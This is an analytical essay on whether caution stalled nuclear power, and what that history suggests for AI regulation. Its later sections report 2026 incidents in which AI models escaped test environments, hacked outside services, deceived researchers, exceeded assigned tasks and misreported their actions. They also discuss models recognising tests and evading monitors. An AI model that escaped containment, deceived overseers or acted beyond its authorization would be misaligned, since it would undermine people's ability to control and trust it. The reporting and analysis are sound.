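Both sides use the mixed comparisons. Supporters of nuclear power compare a few dozen deaths from Chernobyl with millions from coal smoke, while opponents compare 60,000 deaths from Chernobyl with a coal death toll that leaves out smoke. The two consistent comparisons agree much more closely, and coal looks worse in both.

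The evidence of harm at low doses is better for soot than for radiation, since most of the deaths in the larger Chernobyl estimates are attributed to doses far below any that researchers have studied. So it is reasonable to give the soot deaths more weight, but there is no good case for counting the radiation deaths and ignoring the soot deaths.

### How many accidents would cancel the benefit

On the same figures, it would take about 20 accidents a year, each killing 4,000 people, to make nuclear power as deadly as European-type coal. If each accident killed 60,000, it would take 1.3 a year. Gas is much cleaner than coal, and replacing the reactors with it would cause about 7,900 deaths a year. Nuclear power would be as deadly as gas if there were two accidents a year that each killed 4,000 people, or one every seven to eight years that killed 60,000. American coal plants with modern scrubbers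 now have a death rate close to that of gas, so the gas figures apply better to them.

With about 440 reactors in the world, nuclear power would break even with coal on deaths if an accident that killed 60,000 people happened about once every 330 reactor-years, and with gas if one happened about once every 3,300. Reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, with one accident on Chernobyl's scale. That rate is 60 times lower than the break-even rate for coal and six times lower than the one for gas.

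One event is weak evidence for a rate, so the true rate could be about one in 3,600 reactor-years, more than five times the observed rate. Even if the rate is that high and TORCH's highest estimate is right, nuclear power would be about as deadly as gas and far less deadly than the coal plants of the 1980s.

Past reactors clearly saved lives, but this doesn't show that the rules were too strict, because the rules that made reactors expensive may be part of the reason they were safer than coal.

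### Whether strict rules produced the record

In *Fission for Algorithms*, a report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) argue that the nuclear industry's remarkable safety record comes from its safety practices and regulations, because neither radiation nor fission is inherently safe. If so, the record doesn't show how reactors would have performed under looser rules. This is the best reply to the claim that the caution was excessive, and good evidence supports it.

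Some of the evidence comes from Japan, where the Onagawa nuclear plant was closer to the centre of the 2011 earthquake than Fukushima Daiichi. The tsunami at Onagawa was about 13 metres high, but the owner had built the plant more than 14 metres above the sea, and it shut down safely. Fukushima Daiichi's main buildings were at 10 metres. The same national regulator oversaw both plants, so the difference came from the caution of Onagawa's owner, not from stricter rules.

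American evidence is more directly about rules. The *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975 was the first full estimate of how often a reactor core would melt, which it put at about once in 20,000 reactor-years. Guerra and Khlaaf note that the study overlooked causes such as earthquakes and ageing equipment, and that the NRC moved away from it in 1979. The accident at Three Mile Island came soon afterwards, and was a type that the study had rated among the most likely.

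In 1982, researchers working for the NRC estimated the risk of severe core damage from operators' reports of real events between 1969 and 1979. They looked for failures that could have led to a meltdown if something else had also gone wrong, and estimated how likely that further failure was in each case. They put the risk at one severe core damage accident every 220 to 590 reactor-years, at least 30 times the 1975 Reactor Safety Study's figure. Industry reviewers thought that estimate was far too high.

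After Three Mile Island, the NRC and the companies changed operator training, control room design, and emergency planning. Inspectors and managers began to treat *safety culture*, meaning whether staff put safety first and report problems, as part of a plant's safety. By the mid-2000s, the average rate of core damage estimated with the plants' risk models was very roughly one event per 50,000 reactor-years.

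Those are estimates from models, but the record partly supports them. American reactors have run for about 4,500 reactor-years since 1979 without another meltdown. At the rate estimated in 1982, they would have had between 8 and 20, and the chance of having none would be less than one in a thousand. So either the 1982 estimate was too high or the plants became much safer, and probably both. But the record is too short to confirm a rate of one meltdown in 50,000 reactor-years, because a rate as high as one in 1,500 could also have produced none.

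Assuming the reforms prevented 8 to 20 American meltdowns, and that one in ten would have released a large amount of radiation, as the NRC's risk guidelines imply, the reforms saved roughly 3,000 to 8,000 lives if each release would have killed 4,000 people, or 50,000 to 120,000 if each would have killed 60,000.

One in ten may be too low an estimate for the share of meltdowns that release a great deal of radiation. Of the five large reactors that have melted down, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima did, and the one at Three Mile Island did not. The Fukushima reactors were an American design, and radiation and evacuation there killed perhaps 1,400 to 2,400 people. If all 8 to 20 meltdowns had each been as deadly as the whole Fukushima accident, they would have killed about 11,000 to 48,000 people.

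The estimate that caution caused 100,000 to 290,000 deaths in the United States is probably too high. American caution still probably caused more deaths than it prevented, but the ranges for the two overlap, and someone who believes both the 1982 accident rate and the 60,000 figure could reasonably disagree. However, some of the safety improvement would have come without new rules, because the accident destroyed a reactor that had been running for only a few months and no owner wanted the same loss.

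The total also combines rules with very different effects. Training operators and giving them clearer instruments addressed what had gone wrong at Three Mile Island, and cost little compared with a new plant. Much of the growth in construction costs came from changing requirements after crews had poured the concrete. A regulator could probably have achieved most of the safety gains for much less money by settling the design rules before construction began.

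### Land, money and weapons

Deaths are a poor measure of the damage a nuclear accident does. Chernobyl took about 7,800 square kilometres of farmland out of use, and Belarus estimated its losses over 30 years at $235 billion. In 2016 Japan's government estimated that compensation, clean-up and dismantling at Fukushima would cost 21.5 trillion yen, about $200 billion.

If society values preventing a death at $3 million to $7.6 million, roughly the range in the studies of Germany, Fukushima's $200 billion cost is equivalent to 26,000 to 67,000 deaths. That is about as many as TORCH estimates for Chernobyl, although Fukushima's radiation killed few people. Including this cost hardly affects the comparison with coal, since nuclear power would lose its advantage only if there were one to three such accidents every year. It would lose its advantage over gas if there were one every three to eight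 years.

An accident also changes what people will accept, as Fukushima did in Japan and Germany. Deutch (2026), in *Non-Economic Matters Involved in Future Nuclear Deployment*, calculates that meeting a pledge by 33 countries to triple nuclear power by 2050 would take about 1,300 reactors. At the historical rate of two very large accidents in 20,000 reactor-years, a fleet that size would have a very large accident about every eight years. Even if each killed few people, public support would probably not survive, so a large fleet may need stricter safety standards than a small one.

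The risk from weapons is harder still to include. The centrifuges that enrich uranium for reactor fuel can also enrich it for bombs, and reprocessing used fuel separates out plutonium. If extra nuclear power raised the annual chance of a war that killed 50 million people by one in 620, the expected deaths would equal the lives saved by replacing coal. If it replaced gas instead, an increase of one in 6,300 would be enough. Nobody can estimate the increase well enough to say whether it is above or below these thresholds. Most countries with power reactors have never built a bomb, and several nuclear-armed states built bombs before power reactors, so the added risk from an ordinary reactor that buys its fuel abroad is probably small. The added risk is larger when a country builds its own enrichment or reprocessing plants.

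### The American rules since 2025

The United States is now reconsidering how much of this caution to keep. On May 23, 2025, President Donald Trump signed executive orders meant to speed up nuclear construction, partly to power data centres for AI. One of them, Order 14300, set a goal of raising nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts to 400 by 2050. It directed the NRC to rewrite its regulations, decide applications for new reactors within 18 months, and reconsider both the linear no-threshold model and ALARA, the rule that operators keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable". Weeks later, Trump fired NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson without giving a cause.

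The NRC had already refused to drop the linear model in 2021, when it turned down three petitions. Some petitioners argued that low doses are good for people, according to The Hindu's *NRC backs Linear No-Threshold model for radiation safety*. In July 2026 the NRC again kept the model. It found no agreed alternative and no scientific basis for a dose below which cancer risk is zero, and it left the annual limits at 50 mSv for workers and 1 mSv for the public. The 50 mSv limit was looser than the ICRP's recommended average of 20 mSv a year over five years.

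The proposed rule would, however, remove ALARA. Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026) describes its replacement. Employers would have to train workers who might receive more than 1 mSv a year and individually monitor those who might receive more than 5 mSv. For the public, operators could ignore projected doses below 0.25 mSv a year. Above that, they would compare the cost of extra protection with its benefit, for example by valuing each hundredth of a sievert avoided, summed over everyone exposed, at $5,200.

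At a 5% risk of death per sievert, $5,200 per person-rem comes to about $10 million per death prevented. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) says companies generally set their own spending thresholds much higher. If a reactor's electricity cost $50 more per megawatt-hour than coal power, replacing coal plants that killed 22 people per TWh would have cost about $2.3 million per death prevented. By these figures, a dollar spent reducing tiny doses saved far fewer lives than it would have saved replacing dirty coal. The NRC now accepts that ALARA, as applied, may harm society more than the radiation does because it discourages nuclear power.

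Yet the NRC expects the rule to save industry only about $9.5 million a year. If all of that went to power reactors, they would save little more than a cent per megawatt-hour, while an existing reactor costs about $34 per megawatt-hour to run. The estimate leaves out benefits that the NRC couldn't quantify, and the agency's chairman, Ho Nieh, expects the main gains to come from new, smaller reactors whose designers would know exactly what the rules require. Even so, such a small saving is hard to reconcile with the idea that ALARA was a major cause of the stall.

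Guerra and Khlaaf, writing before the proposal came out, feared that the White House would push the NRC to abandon the linear model as well. They defend ALARA as a way to balance risk against cost, but accept that some operators go too far and simply minimise doses. The NRC describes the problem in almost the same terms, but argues that clarifying the standard wouldn't work, while Guerra and Khlaaf want it to keep the standard and correct the practice. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a watchdog group, told NPR that without ALARA, companies would lose the incentive to maintain practices that protect workers.

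The risk to workers isn't negligible. The NRC's proposal would let some of them receive up to 100 mSv in a year, as long as they stayed under 250 mSv over five years, according to ASNT's *NRC Moves to Replace ALARA in Radiation Protection Overhaul* (2026). On the linear model, 250 mSv adds about 1.25 percentage points to a worker's lifetime risk of dying from cancer. The NRC expects operators to use this allowance sparingly, for jobs such as refuelling.

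The comment period closed on August 31, and the NRC refused requests to extend it. The NRC does not seem to have published a final version by early December 2026, though the rule could take effect in early 2027. The Energy Department, which runs its own reactor programme, has already stopped using ALARA.

The NRC has moved faster on procedure. In October it finalised a rule that lets companies reuse safety data from Energy and Defense Department reactors. In November it set strict deadlines for licensing hearings, according to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). Critics worry more about whether the agency can still say no than about any single rule. Guerra and Khlaaf point out that the White House now reviews its regulations. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the NRC had lost its most experienced staff, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing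 commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data*.

Jessica Lovering, who co-wrote the 2016 study of reactor costs, supports nuclear power and considers it very safe. In *When Power Becomes a Liability*, she worries that tying it to one president will reduce public trust in it. In the Philippines, people came to see the Bataan plant as a symbol of the Marcos dictatorship, and the government mothballed the plant soon after Marcos fell.

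Some of the changes save very little. A rule published on November 17 would narrow the work of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the NRC's panel of outside experts, and end its regular reviews of the agency's safety research. It takes effect in February 2027 unless significant objections arrive by December 17. According to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026), the rule would save about $390,000 a year. If an accident like Fukushima costs $200 billion, raising the yearly chance of one across the American fleet by two in a million would cost more on average than the rule saves.

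## How the nuclear case is used in arguments about AI

The United States is loosening its nuclear rules, partly to power AI data centres. People who argue over how to regulate AI also often cite the history of nuclear power. Some blame the loss of nuclear power's benefits on caution, and others blame it on the accidents. Still others care mainly that the stall happened, whether or not it was a mistake.

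AI is compared with nuclear weapons even more often than with nuclear power. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, published in War on the Rocks, the political scientist Rebecca Gibbons writes that analysts have likened AI to more than fifty things, and that the bomb has become the dominant comparison. It is useful for thinking about secrecy and who controls a dangerous technology, but it helps little with excess caution, since hardly anyone thinks countries built too few bombs.

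### Regret

Deaths from a new technology are easier to see than deaths from delaying it, and people who regret the nuclear stall think this is why the rules kept tightening. They expect an AI agency to keep tightening its rules for the same reason, and often make this argument about drug regulators too.

Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests in AI companies, takes this view furthest in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He calls the failure to build reactors "perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in my lifetime" and claims that the precautionary principle was invented to stop them. He believes that any slowing of AI will cause deaths, and he considers deaths "a form of murder" if they could have been prevented by an AI that someone kept from existing.

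The history in the manifesto is weak. Legal scholars usually trace the precautionary principle to West German environmental law of the 1970s, where lawmakers used it largely against air pollution. American reactor orders were already collapsing by then. Andreessen also says President Nixon was right to want 1,000 nuclear plants by 2000. At 1 gigawatt each, they would have generated about 7,900 TWh a year, roughly twice current US electricity use. Nixon's target came from the same mistaken demand forecasts that left utilities with too many power plants.

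The charge of murder also assumes that the AI would be safe. If the AI might kill people, delaying it could prevent deaths as well as cause them, and someone would have to estimate both. Andreessen doesn't do this. He lists "existential risk" among the names for what he calls a campaign of demoralization against technology.

In The Hill's *Regulations based on vibes don't work*, Javorsky is equally gloomy about the history but more careful about the lesson. Javorsky calls the failure to expand nuclear power a moral and strategic tragedy, blames incentives rather than science, and cites more than 8 million deaths a year from fossil fuel pollution. Most of those deaths come from sources other than power plants, such as cars, factories and home heating, so the figure is a poor measure of what reactors could have prevented. Javorsky doesn't simply argue against regulating AI, though, and warns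 against both stifling useful innovation and leaving out safeguards where the evidence calls for them.

Someone who regrets the nuclear stall can still want strict rules for AI. The regret rests on the principle that regulators should count deaths from delay as well as deaths from use. The worst nuclear power accident killed tens of thousands of people at most, so delay probably caused more deaths. But someone who thinks an advanced AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone would put the expected deaths from releasing it at 80 million, more than fifty times the highest defensible estimate for the whole nuclear stall. Others who regret the stall want to keep much of the safety engineering. They credit the containment building with preventing casualties at Three Mile Island, and object only to a licensing system that gave officials no reason to consider a plant's benefits.

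In October 2026, while AI companies were debating whether to slow down, the columnist Duggan Flanakin applied the regret argument to public protest. His column *American Nuclear Runs Through Anti-Nuke, Anti-AI Roadblocks* (Flanakin, 2026) compares opposition to AI and data centres with the campaigns that he says halted American nuclear development four decades ago. He accuses the American Federation of Teachers, a trade union, of helping to shut out nuclear power in the 1980s. But utilities had placed their last reactor orders in 1978, so a campaign in the 1980s could only have affected plants already under construction.

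### Accidents that cost the benefits

Others fear that AI will lose public support as nuclear power did, and conclude that early safety rules would protect its benefits. Researchers at CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, argue in the online journal Just Security that a serious AI incident could turn the public against the technology and bring "overly burdensome regulation". They cite the loss of support for nuclear power after Fukushima, and add that the resulting shortage of reactors now holds back AI.

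The CNAS researchers want to avoid the same heavy regulation that Andreessen does, but they disagree with him about its cause. Andreessen attributes it to people who are afraid of progress and wants to resist them, while the researchers attribute it to disasters and want to prevent those.

Polls support part of this account. *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, a Live Science article by Akhil Bhardwaj, reports that American support for nuclear power fell from a record 69% in 1977 to 46% in 1979, the year of the Three Mile Island accident. The article also says the accident nearly killed the American industry. The polls don't show that, since utilities were already cancelling orders when support was at its highest.

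David Victor, a professor of public policy at the University of California, San Diego, made a similar case in the Los Angeles Times' *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026), but he recommends that AI companies police one another. After Three Mile Island, the nuclear companies realised that one bad operator could ruin them all. In an interview for KPBS's *What can nuclear power's past tell us about AI safety?*, Victor described them as hostages of each other. The companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), through which experts from each company inspect the others' plants. Victor, who sits on INPO's advisory board, credits it with making reactors safer and more profitable.

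Victor sees a resemblance between INPO and a September 2026 proposal by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, to have outside evaluators work inside AI companies and assess the risks of their systems. Victor expects that few companies will want to lend their best engineers or reveal trade secrets. He also says that companies usually join such schemes because they fear the government will otherwise impose something worse, and he doubts that the American government can still make that threat credibly. Bhardwaj adds that nuclear materials are easier to count than algorithms, and that a nuclear plant is harder to hide than a trained AI model, which is a set of files.

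INPO shows how an industry can become safer after an accident, but it didn't bring back growth. American reactors ran for more of each year from the 1980s on, yet no utility ordered a new one for about 30 years. INPO also worked alongside a regulator that could shut plants down, so its record doesn't show what peer review would achieve alone.

### Which causes would decide between them

Both accounts of the stall can be true, since the Soviet Union may have been careless while the United States was too strict. But they lead to opposite conclusions about how strict officials should be with AI, so it matters which one explains more of the stall.

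In the United States, reactor orders had fallen and rules had tightened well before the Three Mile Island accident. This timing is evidence against the view that accidents caused the stall there, and it fits the view that officials tighten rules even without a disaster. It doesn't prove that the tighter rules stopped the orders, because growth in demand for electricity slowed at the same time.

Accidents are a better explanation for the stall in Europe. In 1987, a year after Chernobyl, between 70% and 80% of Italian voters took the anti-nuclear side on each of three referendum questions, and Italy had closed its four plants by 1990. In 2011, after Fukushima, 94% of voters rejected a plan to build new ones. Germany's sudden reversal on nuclear power that year is also hard to explain without Fukushima, even though an earlier government had planned a phase-out.

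Sometimes both accounts fit the same plant. *Nuclear may have had bigger problems than over-regulation* (transhumanist_atom_understander, 2026), a pseudonymous post from November on the forum LessWrong, mentions the Shoreham plant on Long Island, which was finished but never went into commercial service because of local opposition. That looks like excess caution, but it also followed from an accident. The opponents' most effective tool was a requirement for evacuation plans, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had strengthened after Three Mile Island. Local authorities refused to cooperate with a plan, and the requirement helped to close the plant.

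The same post gives a reason to doubt both accounts. In the 2000s and 2010s, American regulators licensed fourteen reactors, but companies built only two, so a refusal to license can't be what stopped the other twelve. Safety rules may still have made them too expensive, and Fukushima made it politically harder for the Obama administration to give more support. But cheap gas and flat demand would probably have stopped most of them anyway. The poster thinks over-regulation, gas and demand are easy to list as causes but hard to rank, which is fair. To the extent that gas and demand explain the stall, it offers no lesson for or against strict regulation.

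It also matters how much a country loses after an accident, and what it gives up to avoid one. As an illustration, suppose strict rules cut the chance of a major accident from 30% to 10%, but also prevent some reactors from being built. The table shows how much of the full benefit a country could expect to keep. It leaves out deaths from the accident itself.

| Reactors the rules prevent | Benefit lost after an accident | Benefit kept without the rules | Benefit kept with the rules |
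|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Half | 85% | 76% |
| 20% | All | 70% | 72% |
| 5% | Half | 85% | 90% |
| 5% | All | 70% | 86% |

In the top row, a country without the rules has a 30% chance of losing half of the benefit, so it keeps 85% on average. With the rules, it builds 80% of the reactors and has a 10% chance of losing half of what those provide, so it keeps 76% on average. Rules that block this many reactors are worthwhile only if an accident would eliminate nearly all of the benefit. Rules that block very few are worthwhile whether an accident would eliminate half of the benefit or nearly all of it.

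After Chernobyl, Italy gave up its whole nuclear programme, while France kept building reactors and still gets most of its electricity from them. No rule Italy made for its own plants could have prevented an accident in the Soviet Union. This weakens the claim that strictness protects a technology's benefits, since a country can lose them through another's carelessness. The claim is stronger as an argument for common international standards.

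The evidence on costs supports people who regret the stall, but mainly where rules changed after construction had begun. An official who learned from both sides of the argument would therefore want demanding rules that are settled before construction begins.

### Proof that a technology can be slowed

The nuclear stall is encouraging for people who want to slow AI, whatever harm it did. In her 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, disputed the common assumption in the field that no one can hold back a technology that is valuable enough. She listed nuclear power among the technologies that societies had held back. The fullest treatment of the nuclear case is *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), an AI Impacts case study by her colleague Jeffrey Heninger.

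Heninger uses "resisted temptation" to mean a case in which someone could expect to gain a lot from a technology but left it alone because it would harm others. He divides countries into four groups. France embraced nuclear power, the United States kept its reactors but made new ones too expensive, Germany decided to close working plants, and Italy has rejected the technology for decades. He estimates how much each of the last three gave up.

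For the United States, he imagines moving 20% of electricity, about 800 TWh a year, from fossil fuels to reactors. He assumes that better rules would make nuclear power $20 per megawatt-hour cheaper than coal, saving $16 billion a year. Using European death rates of 25 per TWh for coal and 3 for gas, he estimates that the switch would prevent about 20,000 deaths a year if the reactors replace coal and 2,000 if they replace gas.

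Heninger's figure of 20,000 lives saved a year is much too high for American coal plants today. They recently caused about 2.5 deaths per TWh among older people, so replacing 800 TWh of coal power would save perhaps 2,000 people a year, about the number he gives for replacing gas. The $16 billion saving depends on building reactors about as cheaply as South Korea does, and there would be no saving if the reactors replaced gas. His estimate of what the United States gives up fits the 1980s and 1990s much better than the present.

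This weakens the American case as an example of temptation. A utility that builds a reactor instead of a coal plant doesn't get paid for the lives it saves, and since gas became cheap it would often have lost money on the reactor, so an executive who turns down the investment isn't resisting a temptation. Germany is a better example because its national government chose to close reactors that already existed. Heninger, citing the working paper by Jarvis and colleagues, compares $3.4 billion a year in operating and carbon costs and 1,100 deaths with a gain of $0.2 billion from less waste and accident risk.

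Heninger also doesn't know why the American rules tightened. Officials may have had no incentive to let anyone build, or activists may have deliberately used the rules to slow construction. People who want to stall AI could copy the activists' methods if the slowdown was planned, but if it was an accident of bureaucracy, the case shows only that a technology can stall, not how to stall one on purpose.

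He draws several lessons that don't depend on the answer. Politics can decide whether people use a technology. Small groups can block single projects and build national movements from those victories. The public can react decisively to a *warning shot*, an event that does limited harm but alerts people to a danger, though the reaction isn't always well considered. These lessons seem right, but a person could accept all of them and still agree with Andreessen that the stall was a catastrophe.

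The decisions behind the nuclear stall were also mostly national. Several rich democracies stopped building reactors while France, South Korea and later China continued, and one country's decision did not bind the others.

### Nuclear-grade safety

Safety engineers tend to cite nuclear power as a success. Heidy Khlaaf proposed in a 2023 paper for the security company Trail of Bits that AI developers should borrow the methods engineers use for safety-critical systems. Her proposal centers on the *operational design domain*, a precise description of the conditions in which a system is meant to work. She later wrote the AI Now Institute's report on nuclear regulation with Sofia Guerra.

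Reactor designers know what the plant is for and where it will stand, so they can list the things that might go wrong, such as a broken pipe or a loss of power, and show that the plant would survive each one. The developer of a general-purpose chatbot usually can't do this, because people may use it for almost anything. Under Khlaaf's approach, the developer would have to define the use before anyone could call the system safe, which would rule out many claims that AI companies now make.

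According to a summary by AInauten, an AI news site, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in the *Guardian* in 2026 that the government should regulate the most advanced AI systems. Developers would need a licence and have to meet minimum safety standards before they build or release these systems, as with nuclear power, aircraft and buildings.

The mention of aircraft and buildings answers the objection that nuclear-grade rules would cause a stall like nuclear power's. Aviation has very strict rules, and flying became much cheaper and much safer under them. Strict standards therefore don't have to cost as much as they did in nuclear power, which is still an example of what they can achieve.

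Russell also brings up Chernobyl to make a point about regulation, rather than to warn that an accident would deprive people of AI's benefits. At an AI summit, NDTV reported, he said the head of an AI company had privately told him that a disaster on Chernobyl's scale would be the best case, because it would make governments regulate. The CNAS researchers fear the same reaction. The executive's hope has some basis, since the nuclear industry improved its training and inspections after Three Mile Island. But Italy responded to Chernobyl by giving up nuclear power altogether, so a disaster is an unreliable way to get good rules.

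Guerra and Khlaaf also worry about influence in the opposite direction, arguing that a supposed AI arms race is distorting how officials weigh the costs and benefits of nuclear rules. In AI Now Institute's *Reject AI as Justification to Roll Back Nuclear Energy Regulations*, adapted from their report, they point out that nuclear projects often take ten to twenty years, far too long to keep up with AI. They add that AI companies are investing in the nuclear companies they plan to buy power from, which could compromise the nuclear companies' safety culture.

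Some of the largest deals don't depend on looser rules for new designs. Flanakin describes a $4.3 billion agreement under which Google will pay for 890 megawatts of extra output from 11 existing reactors, and a $1.6 billion project to restart the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island for Microsoft. Guerra and Khlaaf's warning applies more to the new reactors that the government wants to license quickly.

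### The risk of standing still

*Safe Stasis Fallacy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes up a phrase from Lewis Anslow, who criticised the "propensity to treat technological stagnation as safer than technological acceleration". Nuclear power is the post's leading example. Growing economies still needed electricity, so delaying reactors led to more coal use, even though opponents of reactors were not campaigning for coal.

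The writer then applies this to AI. If developers stopped today, people would still use existing systems to spread disinformation and automate jobs, and society would have those harms without the extra productivity that could pay for, say, a basic income. The writer sees risks in both stopping and continuing, and considers it open to debate whether to speed up, favour safer kinds of technology, or stop completely.

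This claim is more modest than Andreessen's and easier to defend. The nuclear evidence supports it, though closures of working reactors show that the harm depends heavily on what replaces them.

One reader objected that the idea could excuse technologies that only solve problems of their own making. Oil companies, for example, can always promise a cleaner fuel while they go on polluting. The reader added that reactors were meant to replace something harmful, whereas AI image generators replace artists, who weren't harming anyone. So the reader would call stasis a fallacy only where the new technology might be less harmful than what it replaces.

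Another reader, who had worked as a regulator in both industries, thought nuclear power was a poor comparison for AI. This reader argued that anti-nuclear campaigning produced the heavy regulation that made reactors safe. Officials can also control nuclear power through licences, materials and the large sums a plant requires, but they have less control over AI. The reader thought an effective pause on AI was impossible in practice and compared technical progress to the tide.

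The writer replied that the post had claimed only that people make the same error about both industries, and had made no claim about their safety. The writer had the stronger argument on whether public pressure can hold back a technology. If campaigners brought about rules heavy enough to change an entire industry, then public pressure has done so at least once. The former regulator accepted this in part, but still doubted that anyone could organise a pause in AI.

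That doubt is reasonable, and the post doesn't resolve it. The harm from excess caution is also easier to estimate for nuclear power than for AI. In 1975, it was clear that an American utility without a reactor would probably burn coal, and researchers could later estimate how many people the smoke had killed. Nobody can yet say with similar confidence what people would do without a particular AI system, because that depends on what the system would have been able to do.

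## Where the comparison with withholding an aligned AI holds and fails

Suppose a company has built an AI system that is *aligned*, meaning that it reliably pursues what its developers and users intend. Nobody can yet be sure that it is aligned, so the company holds it back, or a government orders the company to. If the system would have helped to cure diseases, some people die who might have lived. This is the same mistake as refusing a sound reactor and burning coal instead.

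Whoever decides whether to release an AI system sees only its test results, and a dangerous system might have produced the same ones. Suppose that of every 100 systems with such results, 95 are aligned and five are dangerous. Waiting delays the benefits of the 95, while releasing them all also releases the five. Nuclear regulators had little reason to consider the benefits lost by delaying safe reactors. Whether their example is a reason to wait less for AI depends on how much harm the five could do and whether waiting would help identify them.

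### The pauses of 2026

Developers held back AI systems several times in 2026, and the fullest record comes from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. In July its models broke out of a test environment and hacked five services, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). In early August the company also concluded that Astra, a model it was preparing to release, might have hacking abilities at the "Critical" level of OpenAI's risk scale.

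OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer, while smaller runs continued. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) mentions "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the new security standards but gives no figure for them. It estimates that monitoring the models takes about 20% as much computing power as running them.

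In September a research model exploited a configuration error and reached a chatbot on the internet from an environment that was supposed to be offline. OpenAI paused training and internal use of its most capable models for 11 days, and set teams of AI agents to look for ways out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape to the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, now without internet access. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that later in October METR and Redwood Research, two groups that evaluate AI safety, reported several new vulnerabilities. It isn't clear whether those were still open when training resumed.

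OpenAI also cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model disregarded instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. OpenAI gave a milder account, saying the model fell short at "staying within scope and authorization" and at telling users what it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, gave much the same reasons in UA.News' *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra release after tests*. The company released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, so customers waited two and a half to seven weeks longer than planned for a better Astra.

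Each of these decisions followed a specific failure, so they are more like the 1985 shutdown of Browns Ferry, after inspectors had recorded hundreds of violations, than Germany's closure of reactors that had no fault. None of them is therefore a clear example of withholding an aligned system, and as far as anyone can tell, the harm was mostly lost money and time.

That could change. By late November, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were saying that some unreleased models might never reach the public, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), a Brazilian account of Axios reporting. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for a limit on the most powerful systems until someone finds reliable ways to control them. Anthropic had delayed a stage of training to improve safety. Neither company had announced a general halt, and OpenAI was still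 releasing less capable models.

### The worst case

The TORCH report's upper estimate for Chernobyl is 60,000 deaths worldwide. The worst outcome researchers fear from AI is that a system far more capable than people escapes control and kills everyone, which would be 8 billion deaths, or about 130,000 times as many. Countries could also learn from a reactor accident, as the United States did when it retrained operators after Three Mile Island, but nobody would be left to learn from an extinction.

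In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom replies that a world without advanced AI isn't safe either. Disease, ageing and other causes kill 170,000 people a day, and a *superintelligence*, an AI far beyond human ability, might prevent most of those deaths. He compares the decision to build one to that of a patient with severe heart disease, who must choose between a dangerous operation now and a growing risk of death if he waits, and he rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette.

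The surgery comparison is useful for correcting people who assume delay does no harm. But if an operation kills one patient, the surgeon can still do better with the next. In Bostrom's case everyone has the operation at once, including the young and healthy, who would gain from waiting for a better surgeon. He accepts that people's interests differ, and that the old and the sick should generally want superintelligence sooner.

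The comparison with nuclear power works better for today's AI systems than for a superintelligence. The break-ins of 2026 did limited damage, and companies could investigate them and repair their defences. If the worst a system could do is comparable to a reactor accident, the nuclear lesson about the harm caused by delay applies fairly directly. Researchers disagree about how capable a system would have to be before it could do far worse, and the strength of the comparison depends more on that question than on the history of nuclear power.

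### How anyone learns that it is safe

Physicists understood fission before utilities built reactors, and the world's reactors have since run for about 20,000 reactor-years. Unlike a reactor, an AI system might behave differently when it is being tested. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the commentator Zvi notes that OpenAI's tests found more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra can recognise a test than they found for its predecessor. Good behaviour in tests is therefore weaker evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere.

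A safety test can become much less informative if dangerous systems recognise it. Suppose one system in five is dangerous, and aligned systems pass the test 95% of the time. If dangerous systems pass only 10% of the time, a pass lowers the chance that a system is dangerous from 20% to under 3%. If they recognise the test and pass 90% of the time, a pass lowers that chance only to 19%.

Other evidence about a model can also get worse as its test scores improve. On one of OpenAI's internal tests of how models use a computer, 18.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol's results were misaligned, compared with 3.4% of GPT-6 Astra's, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. But Astra's written reasoning, which researchers read to find out why a model did something, was harder to monitor in tests of the model's ability to evade oversight.

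Nuclear companies and airlines often have to present a *safety case*, a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* would require something similar before a company continues any frontier training run, but describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". Safety cases are difficult to make for AI because new behaviour can emerge at each new level of ability. Thirty years of safe operation at a pressurised-water reactor is good evidence about the next reactor of the same design, but years of safe use of one AI model are much weaker evidence about a more capable successor.

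The evidence about reactors was also poor when governments had to decide. American estimates of the chance of a meltdown differed by a factor of at least 30 between 1975 and 1982. Engineers learned much of what they know by running plants, and there would be no safety record if everyone had waited for one before building. This is a real argument for releasing AI in stages and watching what happens, provided that people can survive the failures along the way.

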